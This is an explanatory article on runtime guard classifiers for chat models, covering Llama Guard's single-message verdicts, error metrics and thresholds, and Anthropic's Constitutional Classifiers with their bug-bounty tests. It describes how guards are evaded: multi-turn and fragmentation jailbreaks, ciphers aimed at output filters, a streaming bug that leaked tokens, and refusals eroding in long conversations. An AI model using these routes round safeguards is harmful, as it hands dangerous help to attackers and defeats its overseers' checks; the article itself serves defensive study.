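# Message-level and conversation-level classifiers as runtime guards for chat models

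## What a runtime guard is and what it can read

A runtime guard is a classifier that checks the exchange between a user and a chat model while the model is in use, and can block, reroute or report what it finds. Chat models are large language models trained to hold a conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are also trained to decline harmful requests, which is called trained refusal. A guard is a separate program with its own training data and its own mistakes. Some guards are language models themselves. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers the chat model computes internally instead of its text.

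A guard's block and a trained refusal are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", for both, and Anthropic points developers to a second field that names the classifier responsible.

### The path of a message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rust off a bicycle chain. An input guard reads the question first. If the guard labels it "safe", the chat model writes a reply, and an output guard reads that reply before the user sees it. A harmful request has to get past the input guard, the model's own refusal and the output guard before the user gets any help from it. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse, and guards exist largely to catch what jailbreaks let through.

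A guard has more to check when the model is an agent, meaning that it can operate other software. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets companies attach guards to the models they use. For agents, these guards can also check the command that the agent proposes to send to a tool and whatever the tool sends back.

A guard's response when it fires is a separate setting. Microsoft offers two responses for models. The guard can annotate the text, which labels it for the developer and lets it through, or it can annotate and block it. Other guards stop a reply partway. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes how a request that a classifier declines can go to a different Claude model. Later requests in the same conversation then usually go straight to that model for about an hour. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose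 gentler steps for a conversation that looks increasingly risky, such as a warning, added friction or an entry in an audit log.

How many mistakes are acceptable from a guard depends on what the system does when the guard flags something. Users won't notice a false alarm that is only logged, but they lose the answer if it cuts off a reply.

### Text read, unit judged, timing

The builder of a guard has to decide how much text it reads, what unit its verdict covers, and when it runs. The field's terms blur these choices. For example, "multi-turn guard" might mean a guard that reads many turns or one that judges many turns, so a buyer who wanted the second could end up with the first.

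Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes an example conversation for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts and replies. A user asks what colour an apple is, and the chat model answers that it is red. The user then asks about the sky, and the chat model answers that it is blue. The guard receives all four messages, but its instructions limit the safety assessment to the chat model's last message. If the earlier answer had been a recipe for poison, the correct verdict on the last message would still be "safe".

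The conversation history helps a guard interpret a message. "It's blue" means little without the question, and Meta specifies that a guard checking a reply must also see the user's message. But those instructions don't require the guard to check whether the answers so far are harmful when taken together.

A guard could also judge more than it reads at once, for example by scoring one exchange at a time and adding the scores to a running total to reach a verdict on the conversation. It is therefore safer to name guards by what they judge. A message-level guard judges one user message or one reply, however much it has read. An exchange classifier judges a reply in the context of the input that produced it. A conversation-level monitor judges the whole dialogue so far. The first two types are not sharply distinct. Llama Guard 4 is close to the borderline because its verdict on a reply concerns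 that one message but depends on the prompt.

The timing of a guard's checks affects what users see and when. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two modes for its guardrails software. By default, every check finishes before the user sees anything. In the faster mode, the input checks run first, and the reply then streams to the user as the model writes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise that holds back each chunk of a reply until the guard has scanned it. AWS also has an asynchronous mode that shows chunks immediately and blocks later ones if the guard finds a problem, but by then the user has already seen the earlier chunks.

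A streaming guard updates its verdict while the model is still writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. After every token (a word or piece of a word), their output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to turn out harmful, and the system halts the reply when the estimate passes a set level. Even a short delay in halting can matter. A bug in their test let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak (one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain) until the researchers traced it to the bug.

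### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A guard's verdict is usually based on a score. The original *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes this score from the probability of the first token of its answer, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". The guard fires when the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs it.

Suppose 10,000 exchanges pass through a guard and 100 of them are harmful. The counts below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any real guard.

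| Exchanges | Total | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 189 | 80 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, which is 90% at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, which is 1% (99 out of 9,900) at the lower threshold and about 0.1% at the higher one. At the higher threshold, the guard wrongly flags 89 fewer harmless exchanges but misses 20 more harmful ones.

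At the lower threshold, more than half of the 189 flags land on harmless exchanges, even though the false-positive rate is only 1%. The example also assumes that one exchange in a hundred is harmful, which is probably too high for an ordinary chatbot. If only 10 of the 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the two rates stayed the same, the guard would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. One response is to set the false-positive rate first and accept whatever recall results. In one set of comparisons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, sets every threshold so that the guard refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measures how many attacks get through.

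A false-positive rate also means little unless readers know what traffic it was measured on and whether it counts messages or conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports separate rates for long random traffic and for short "hard negatives", which are harmless items that resemble harmful ones. It also tracks the share of missed multi-turn attacks separately. *HRGuard* (2026), which deals with manipulation in relationships, reports the share of dialogues in which its guard fires at least once. A guard has many chances to fire in a long dialogue, so small error rates per message add up to larger ones per conversation.

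AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a guard's scores without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful chats score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful chat scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

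A high AUROC can result from a quirk of the test data. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 test sessions, every session labelled as a gradual attack had three user messages, while every session in the comparison group had one. A program that only counted messages would reach a perfect AUROC of 1.0.

Attack success rate is the share of attempted harmful tasks on which an attack obtains the harmful answer. It describes the whole system, because an attack succeeds only if the model complies and every guard misses it. It also depends on how hard the attackers try, which is why the security nonprofit FAR.AI reports how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines this as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5. The same search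 found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200 for those models. These figures do not show how much of the difference comes from trained refusals and how much from guards.

### Why providers add guards to trained refusals

The plainest reason to add a guard is that people get around a model's trained refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of research by Sharma and colleagues, reports a test of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a guard, the model refused 14% of them. Adding classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks of the time, so the 14% applies to hard cases, not to harmful questions in general.

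Sharma and colleagues also argue for layered defenses, comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. If a model and a guard each miss one attack in ten, independently of each other, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, the guard adds almost nothing.

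How quickly a guard can be repaired also matters. Sharma and colleagues generate training data for their classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so when a new kind of attack appears, they can revise the list and retrain the guard without changing the chat model.

Layering guards has not made any system fully secure. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, its testers went from needing minutes to find a universal jailbreak to needing several hours over successive models.

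### Attacks that take more than one message

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages, each of which may look harmless alone. Researchers disagree, mostly implicitly, about where the harm in such an attack must appear.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector on 98,626 conversations, some of which start on an innocent topic and drift towards a harmful request over 6 to 34 turns. The paper labels a conversation a jailbreak if any reply in it contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. Under that definition, an output guard that judges one reply at a time could in principle catch every case if it were accurate enough.

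Mishra and colleagues define their target so that it could not. They call it conversational risk accumulation, and a session *S* counts only if it meets three conditions:

- The session as a whole violates the policy.
- Every turn looks acceptable when scored alone: max *g*(*tᵢ*) < *τ*, where *g* is the score of turn *tᵢ* and *τ* is the threshold for single turns.
- Some scorer with access to the earlier turns would fire: max *G*(*tᵢ* | *S*₁…*ᵢ*₋₁) ≥ *θ*, where *θ* is the threshold for the session.

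In a fragmentation attack, a user breaks a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, gets an acceptable answer to each, and assembles the pieces. A guard that scores each turn alone misses this by definition. The case for conversation-level monitors depends largely on how often real attacks take this form.

Persistence alone can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with two harmful prompts. One sought specialised medical advice and the other sought information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and was instructed to keep pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

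They count depth in messages, starting at 0 with the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they had both sides write two alternatives at every step, which produced a tree of 2,048 paths. They built ten of these trees for each pairing of model and prompt. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per pairing. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 labelled safe.

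| Model | Prompt | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and then slowed. The simulated user's messages grew milder even as the replies kept getting worse. For much of the stretch after depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard 4 rated about half of these messages or more as safe. A guard that reads only user messages therefore has less evidence of harm when the replies are at their worst. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions still in the conversation make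 further ones more likely, but they note that their design cannot separate this effect from those of repetition or length.

The study used only two prompts, so its thousands of conversations give a steady estimate only for those two. The first-reply figures come from just 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, so 85% is 17 replies. The simulated user had the same weights as the model it was pressing, and no human checked the labels. Llama Guard 4's standard policy also classes any specialised medical advice as unsafe, so some of the "unsafe" replies to the medical prompt may have been fairly ordinary information about doses. The study included no harmless conversations of the same length, so we can't tell how often the judge flags late replies in general.

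Still, the direction of the result is believable, and closed models are also vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and none resisted every attack. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Salmani and Lewis's data are better evidence for having a runtime guard at all than for their suggestion that safeguards may need to work at the level of the conversation. Their judge was Llama Guard 4, a runtime guard, and it labelled replies one by one. Placed after the model with the same settings, it would have flagged every failure they counted as soon as the model produced it. If a harmful procedure had been split across fifty acceptable answers, the judge would have labelled each one safe.

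## Llama Guard: a verdict on the latest message

Llama Guard, the judge in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, is a family of guard models that Meta has released since December 2023. Each is a language model that reads a list of harm categories and a chat transcript, labels one message "safe" or "unsafe", and names the category that an unsafe message violates. Anyone can download the models, and researchers who build newer guards routinely compare them with Llama Guard.

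### How the guard reaches a verdict

Before Llama Guard, a developer who wanted to filter a chatbot would probably have used a tool for moderating online posts, such as OpenAI's moderation API or the Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Inan and colleagues noted that these tools did not distinguish a user asking for something from a chatbot providing it. They also noted that each tool enforced a fixed policy, and that outsiders could not retrain it because the provider offered access only through an API.

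Inan and colleagues instead put the whole task into a prompt that the operator can edit. It has four parts:

1. The policy, which is a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each.
2. The role to judge, either the user or the chatbot.
3. The conversation, which can be a single message or many turns.
4. The answer format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

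In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard judges the two messages in separate calls to the same model, and only the prompt changes. The correct label for the user's message is "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules. The correct output for the chatbot's reply is "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning. Meta specifies that the prompt for judging the user's message must leave out the chatbot's reply.

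An operator can choose between checking prompts and checking only replies. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the information page for the current version, checking prompts catches unsafe content before the chat model answers. Checking only replies lets the chat model respond safely to an unsafe prompt, and the user loses the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking replies but led to more refusals overall.

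Operators can change the policy by rewriting the list of harm categories in the first part of the prompt. A guard could ignore that list and flag whatever it learned to flag in training, so Inan and colleagues altered some training examples to discourage this. In some, they deleted categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary, for example, should count as safe if the policy lists only sexual content. The researchers also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number went with which harm.

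*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, used this flexibility to put its own policy of 13 categories into the prompt of Llama Guard 3. It also fine-tuned the model on 16,846 labelled examples, which was possible only because Meta publishes the weights.

### Training data and scores in 2023

Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on a small dataset. They took conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness and kept only the first user message of each. One of Meta's internal models generated new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which usually attacks models to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and reply.

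This produced 13,997 pairs, and three quarters of them went into training. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and only 89 on self-harm. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs.

The Llama Guard paper measures performance with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged. AUPRC summarises how much precision the guard keeps as the flagging threshold falls and recall rises. A perfect guard scores 1.

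| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because the same team labelled the training and test data under the same policy. The last two rows give a fairer comparison. On OpenAI's set of 1,680 prompts, Llama Guard roughly tied with OpenAI's own tool, then pulled ahead with a score of 0.872 when the researchers added two to four examples per category to its prompt. On ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real chatbot use, Llama Guard scored highest of the three tools, but none of them did well.

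Inan and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, giving it only instructions. On Meta's prompts, GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the harmful ones, against 86.4% for Llama Guard at a threshold of 0.5. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 71.7% against Llama Guard's 88.0%. Even in 2023, then, part of the advantage of a small specialised guard was that it was cheaper and open.

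### From version 1 to version 4

| Version | Harm categories | Input | What the instruction asks the guard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Text | The chosen speaker "in the above conversation" |
| 2 | 11 | Text | Only the chosen speaker's last message |
| 3 | 13 or 14 | Text in eight languages; one model also takes one image | Only the chosen speaker's last message |
| 4 | 14 | Text and several images | Only the chosen speaker's last message |

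The policy's content changed as well as its length. Version 1's standard text listed what a chatbot could do as well as what it should not do. For example, a chatbot could explain how people manufacture illegal drugs, but not give step-by-step instructions. Meta's standard descriptions for version 2 contain only prohibitions, so the guard has less guidance on borderline cases unless the operator adds the permissions back. Version 2 also introduced the category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice.

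Version 3 came in sizes of 1, 8 and 11 billion parameters, and Meta aligned its categories with those of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The new categories covered defamation, elections and, for the 8-billion-parameter model, the abuse of tools that run code. Meta reports in *Llama Guard 3 8B* that this model beat version 2 on the company's internal tests, with a much lower false-positive rate.

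Llama Guard 4 followed in 2025. Meta made it by cutting down the chat model Llama 4 Scout. Some of Scout's layers each contain one block that processes every token and sixteen others that each process only some tokens. Meta removed those sixteen from each layer and fine-tuned the smaller model without any further general training. The training data combined version 3's data with new multilingual examples and examples containing several images. The model runs on a single GPU.

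### A whole transcript in, one message judged

Every version of Llama Guard accepts a transcript of many turns, but the verdict is on the latest message, a point that descriptions of it often get wrong. From version 2 on, the instruction tells the model to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message. Version 1's instruction is less clear, since it asks for an assessment of the user or the chatbot "in the above conversation", which could mean every turn. But Inan and colleagues had discarded every later turn from their source conversations, so the model had no examples of harm building up over a dialogue to learn from.

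*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard for long conversations that mix text and images, describes Llama Guard 4 in two ways. Its survey of earlier work credits Llama Guard 4 with extending moderation to multi-turn settings, while its appendix classes it as "single-turn". Both descriptions are partly true, because Llama Guard 4 reads many turns but judges only one.

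Their experiment required two verdicts on every dialogue, one on the user's side as a whole and one on the assistant's. Because Llama Guard 4 can only assess whoever speaks in the final turn, they had to query it twice. For the first call they deleted the assistant's last reply so that the transcript ended with the user, and for the second they passed in the full dialogue.

The test set had 330 dialogues, with the user's side labelled unsafe in 170 and the assistant's side in 129. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13 of the 170 unsafe user sides (7.65%) and 22 of the 129 unsafe assistant sides (17.05%). It wrongly flagged no user sides and five assistant sides. LLaVAShield, which the researchers had trained on dialogues from the same collection, caught 91.76% of the unsafe user sides and 87.60% of the unsafe assistant sides.

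These recall figures make Llama Guard 4 look worse than it is, because the labels apply to the whole dialogue, while the guard judged only the latest message. Huang and colleagues assumed the user's side of each attack dialogue was unsafe because the user was an attacker. If the attacker made the revealing request in the third message and ended with a mild follow-up, the guard could correctly judge the last message safe even though the dialogue was unsafe. A real product would also call the guard at every turn and could stop the conversation at the first flag.

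The appendix gives a rough idea of how much this mismatch matters. Huang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 detected unsafe user input in 33 (25.58%) of the 129 dialogues in which both sides were unsafe, whereas the two-call test caught only 13 in the whole set. The set-up must have been different, and they probably fed the guard separate turns, since they call it "single-turn" in the appendix. It still missed about three quarters of the attacks, so the mismatch explains only part of the failure.

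Other researchers have tested Llama Guard differently. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gave Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages from each attack. *TRACE* (2026) told it to consider the whole conversation when judging the last message. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the smallest version of Llama Guard reached an AUROC of only 0.695 on multi-turn attacks written by people. To interpret a score for Llama Guard on multi-turn attacks, a reader needs to know what the guard received and which message it judged.

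In ordinary use, the guard may not receive the conversation history. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3, which is code that makes the model easier to call, takes one user prompt and, optionally, one reply per call.

*SpecGuard* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that such guards do not use the order of the turns in their verdicts, even when they have the full history. This probably goes too far as a claim about what the models can do, since a language model reads the turns in order and could use that order. But Llama Guard's standard instruction does not tell it to look for gradual escalation.

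### How Llama Guard 4 compares with other guards

Most recent comparisons report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. On the assistant's side of the LLaVAShield test, for example, Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 81.48% but a recall of 17.05%, which gives an F1 of 28.21%.

On Meta's own test of English replies, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of the harmful ones and flags 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it catches 43% of the harmful replies and flags 3% of the harmless ones. Blocking 11% of harmless replies would make an ordinary chatbot too frustrating to use. However, Meta does not describe the harmless replies it tested, and they may well be harder to judge than everyday chat.

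Test results differ on whether version 4 improves on version 3. Meta reports a clear gain in English. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a competing guard from Alibaba, and *RealGuard* (2026) both find a small loss.

| F1 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal test, English replies | 53 | 61 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, English prompts | 79.4 | 75.9 |
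| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, English replies | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| *RealGuard*, prompts | 68.8 | 65.5 |

The two outside evaluations report nearly the same scores on individual prompt benchmarks. Llama Guard 4's lowest score, for example, is 51.3 in one and 51.22 in the other. *RealGuard*'s overall averages are about ten points lower than the other's, probably because it weights each benchmark by its number of items.

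Meta says it leaves competitors out of its comparison because they follow different safety policies. This is a fair objection to ranking Llama Guard against other companies' guards on public benchmarks, where a guard loses points for following its own rules. It is a weaker defence of version 4 against version 3, because the two share nearly the same categories. Version 3 may be the better choice for a product that handles only English text, and it is also smaller.

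Newer guards score higher on the public benchmarks. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard, an open guard from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, averages 85.8 on English prompts and 79.9 on replies. The largest Qwen3Guard model averages 90.0 on prompts, although that figure uses the better of its two settings on each benchmark.

Llama Guard 4's one clear strength in these comparisons is that it rarely raises false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) compares it with several other guards, including a 4-billion-parameter one by the same authors. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless items, the lowest share of any guard compared. The 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. But Llama Guard 4's F1 in English was 13 to 15 points lower than that of the 4-billion-parameter guard, which is a third of its size.

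Llama Guard misses even more harmful content outside English. On the multilingual benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026), Llama Guard 4's recall was 30% at best. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 45–47% of the harmful items and 45–46% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between the two.

An operator can recover some of the missed cases by lowering the threshold. F1 measures the guard at a single threshold, so a guard that ranks messages fairly well can still score poorly if its threshold is too high. Full score curves from these comparisons are needed to tell how much of Llama Guard 4's deficit comes from a high threshold and how much from poor ranking.

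### What the design offers and what it gives up

Llama Guard's appeal is mostly practical. It needs only the text and any images, so a developer can place it before or after any chat model, including one available only through an API. It keeps no record between calls. A company can run it on its own machines and avoid sending users' messages to another firm. Meta's licence is permissive for most businesses, though companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission.

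The design is also fairly easy to audit. The policy is plain text, so anyone who has saved the prompt can rerun the same check, then delete a category and see whether the verdict changes. However, the output gives little detail. A reviewer who sees a code such as "S2" knows that the guard detected a non-violent crime, but not which sentence triggered the verdict or why.

Some categories, such as defamation and false claims about voting, also require current facts that the guard may not have. Meta recommends more complex systems for products where those harms matter a lot. Because the guard is itself a language model, an attacker can write text with instructions meant to change its verdict. Meta offers a separate pair of small models, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect such attacks.

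Llama Guard's final-turn limit is a minor weakness when a single reply is dangerous in itself, because that reply is the last message when the guard runs. The limit matters most against fragmentation attacks, which split a harmful request across several messages, because Llama Guard does not combine its verdicts on separate messages.

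## Constitutional Classifiers in 2025: separate filters for input and output

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrower purpose than Llama Guard's. The design that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 used one classifier for the input and another for the output. Anthropic has since replaced that design, and *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a system that reads the input and output together.

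The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which keep working from one question to the next. An untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell which were wrong, so an attack that worked only once would be much less useful to them. When the classifiers went into service in May 2025, Anthropic said it did not intend them to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

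### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" in the name is the written list of forbidden and allowed content. Anthropic's short example allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. The full list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading the controls on buying them.

The allowed list is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as soap and batteries, everyday requests like making a sandwich, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Those crimes count as "harmless" only for this guard, so Claude's trained refusals have to handle them.

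Anthropic turned the lists into training data with a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse. This model wrote requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes with several changes at once. They also added harmless material from outside contractors, and used no customer conversations for this.

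For the first prototype, a model also generated new attacks, including some spread over several turns. Sharma and colleagues dropped this step for a later version because the examples it produced that were meant to be benign were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

In one experiment, adding the examples generated from the long allowed list improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because, if a classifier confuses baking with weapons chemistry, its operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking questions about baking, which lets more attacks through.

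### What each classifier read

The input classifier was a language model prompted with the whole dialogue. It had to judge whether any turn so far, from either side, contained or requested information useful for chemical weapons, and it gave its verdict by completing a sentence. This made it closer to a conversation-level monitor than Llama Guard 4, because a dangerous third message would still affect the verdict at the tenth. But the prompt was about individual turns, so a classifier that followed it literally would miss fragmentation attacks.

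The same prompt instructed the classifier to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private language, whatever the content. A coded reply may make no sense without the message that set up the code. The output classifier read only the reply, so it depended on the input classifier to catch that message first.

Both classifiers worked best when Anthropic built them from a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suspect that assistant training gives a model a separate notion of harm that interferes with the narrower definition.

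### A score at every token

For the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues added a value head, a small extra layer, to a language model. The value head produces a running estimate of harm, a score between 0 and 1 at each token.

Each training example is a reply of *T* tokens with a single label *y* for the whole reply, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training then reduces this loss:

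Loss = *λ* · *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, …, *T*

The first term, weighted by *λ*, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It acts as a regulariser that discourages the model from losing its general grasp of language. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty for the harm prediction *p*ₖ at token *k*. It equals −ln *p*ₖ for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty.

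The obvious choice for *p*ₖ is the raw score at token *k*. The trouble is that the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Once a single score has crossed the threshold, the later scores make no difference to the user. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved towards the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far. An invented four-token reply shows the effect:

| Prediction used | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total BCE if harmless | Total BCE if harmful |
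|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 6.57 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.72 | 3.37 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the stream stops at the second token. If the reply was harmless, the user loses the rest of it, and the cumulative maximum more than doubles the penalty for that false alarm. If the reply was harmful, stopping was correct, and the cumulative maximum removes the penalty for the low scores that follow.

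The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction, which can make training unstable. The researchers blended the two choices, writing *s*ₖ for the raw score:

*p*ₖ = (1 − *ω*) · *s*ₖ + *ω* · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 by three quarters of the way through training, so the early stages are stable and the final stage matches real use.

Classifiers that generated their verdicts as text, as the input classifier did, were more accurate than value heads at judging both inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues still used a value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

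A streaming guard can also flag a harmful reply too late. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 outputs from attacks, of which the later version of the system blocked 96.7%. Where the output classifier had blocked a reply, they cut the reply at the token where the classifier fired and had a language model check the text up to that point. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful information, which adds roughly a third to the 330 or so attacks that the system missed outright.

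### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by classifiers that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

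An automatic grader compared each answer with a helpful-only model's output for the same question. It counted how many of the expected details the answer included, and the answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. Participants learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

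None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine got answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report got answers to more than five questions, and the best participant reached six across all their reports. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours some participants reported. The average was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure, "over 3,000 hours", is the cautious end of that estimate.

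The researchers did not count the report that had benefited from a bug in the test that let through up to 128 tokens after a flag. Excluding it is fair when measuring the classifier, because the classifier had fired. But an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

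The grading probably made the prototype look weaker than it was, because many of the highest-scoring attacks had drawn long or generic replies that matched the grader's keywords but weren't much use. On the other hand, the payment rules gave participants little reason to seek more than half the detail in an answer. The biggest qualification is that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and a guard that strict is hard to get past but would be unacceptable to almost all users.

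Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against different set-ups. The attack success rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model and 14% for Claude with its trained refusals. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the classifiers lowered the rate far more than the trained refusals did. The helpful-only model's rate was already low, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the guards that the answers were no longer harmful.

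To connect this with actual weapons, the researchers sketched a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success at a step with full detail from the model and 50% with half the detail. Based on their best attacker, they gave someone facing the guard a 60% chance of getting full detail and a 40% chance of getting half, which averages to a 77% chance of success per step. The chance of finishing is then about 8% without the guard and about two in a million with it. They present this only as an illustration. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries, though a real person who got a step wrong could often ask again.

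### A version cheap enough to use

The high refusal rate came from the prototype. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with more data, more kinds of rewriting and a longer allowed list.

| | Prototype | Improved version, same rules | Version for chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
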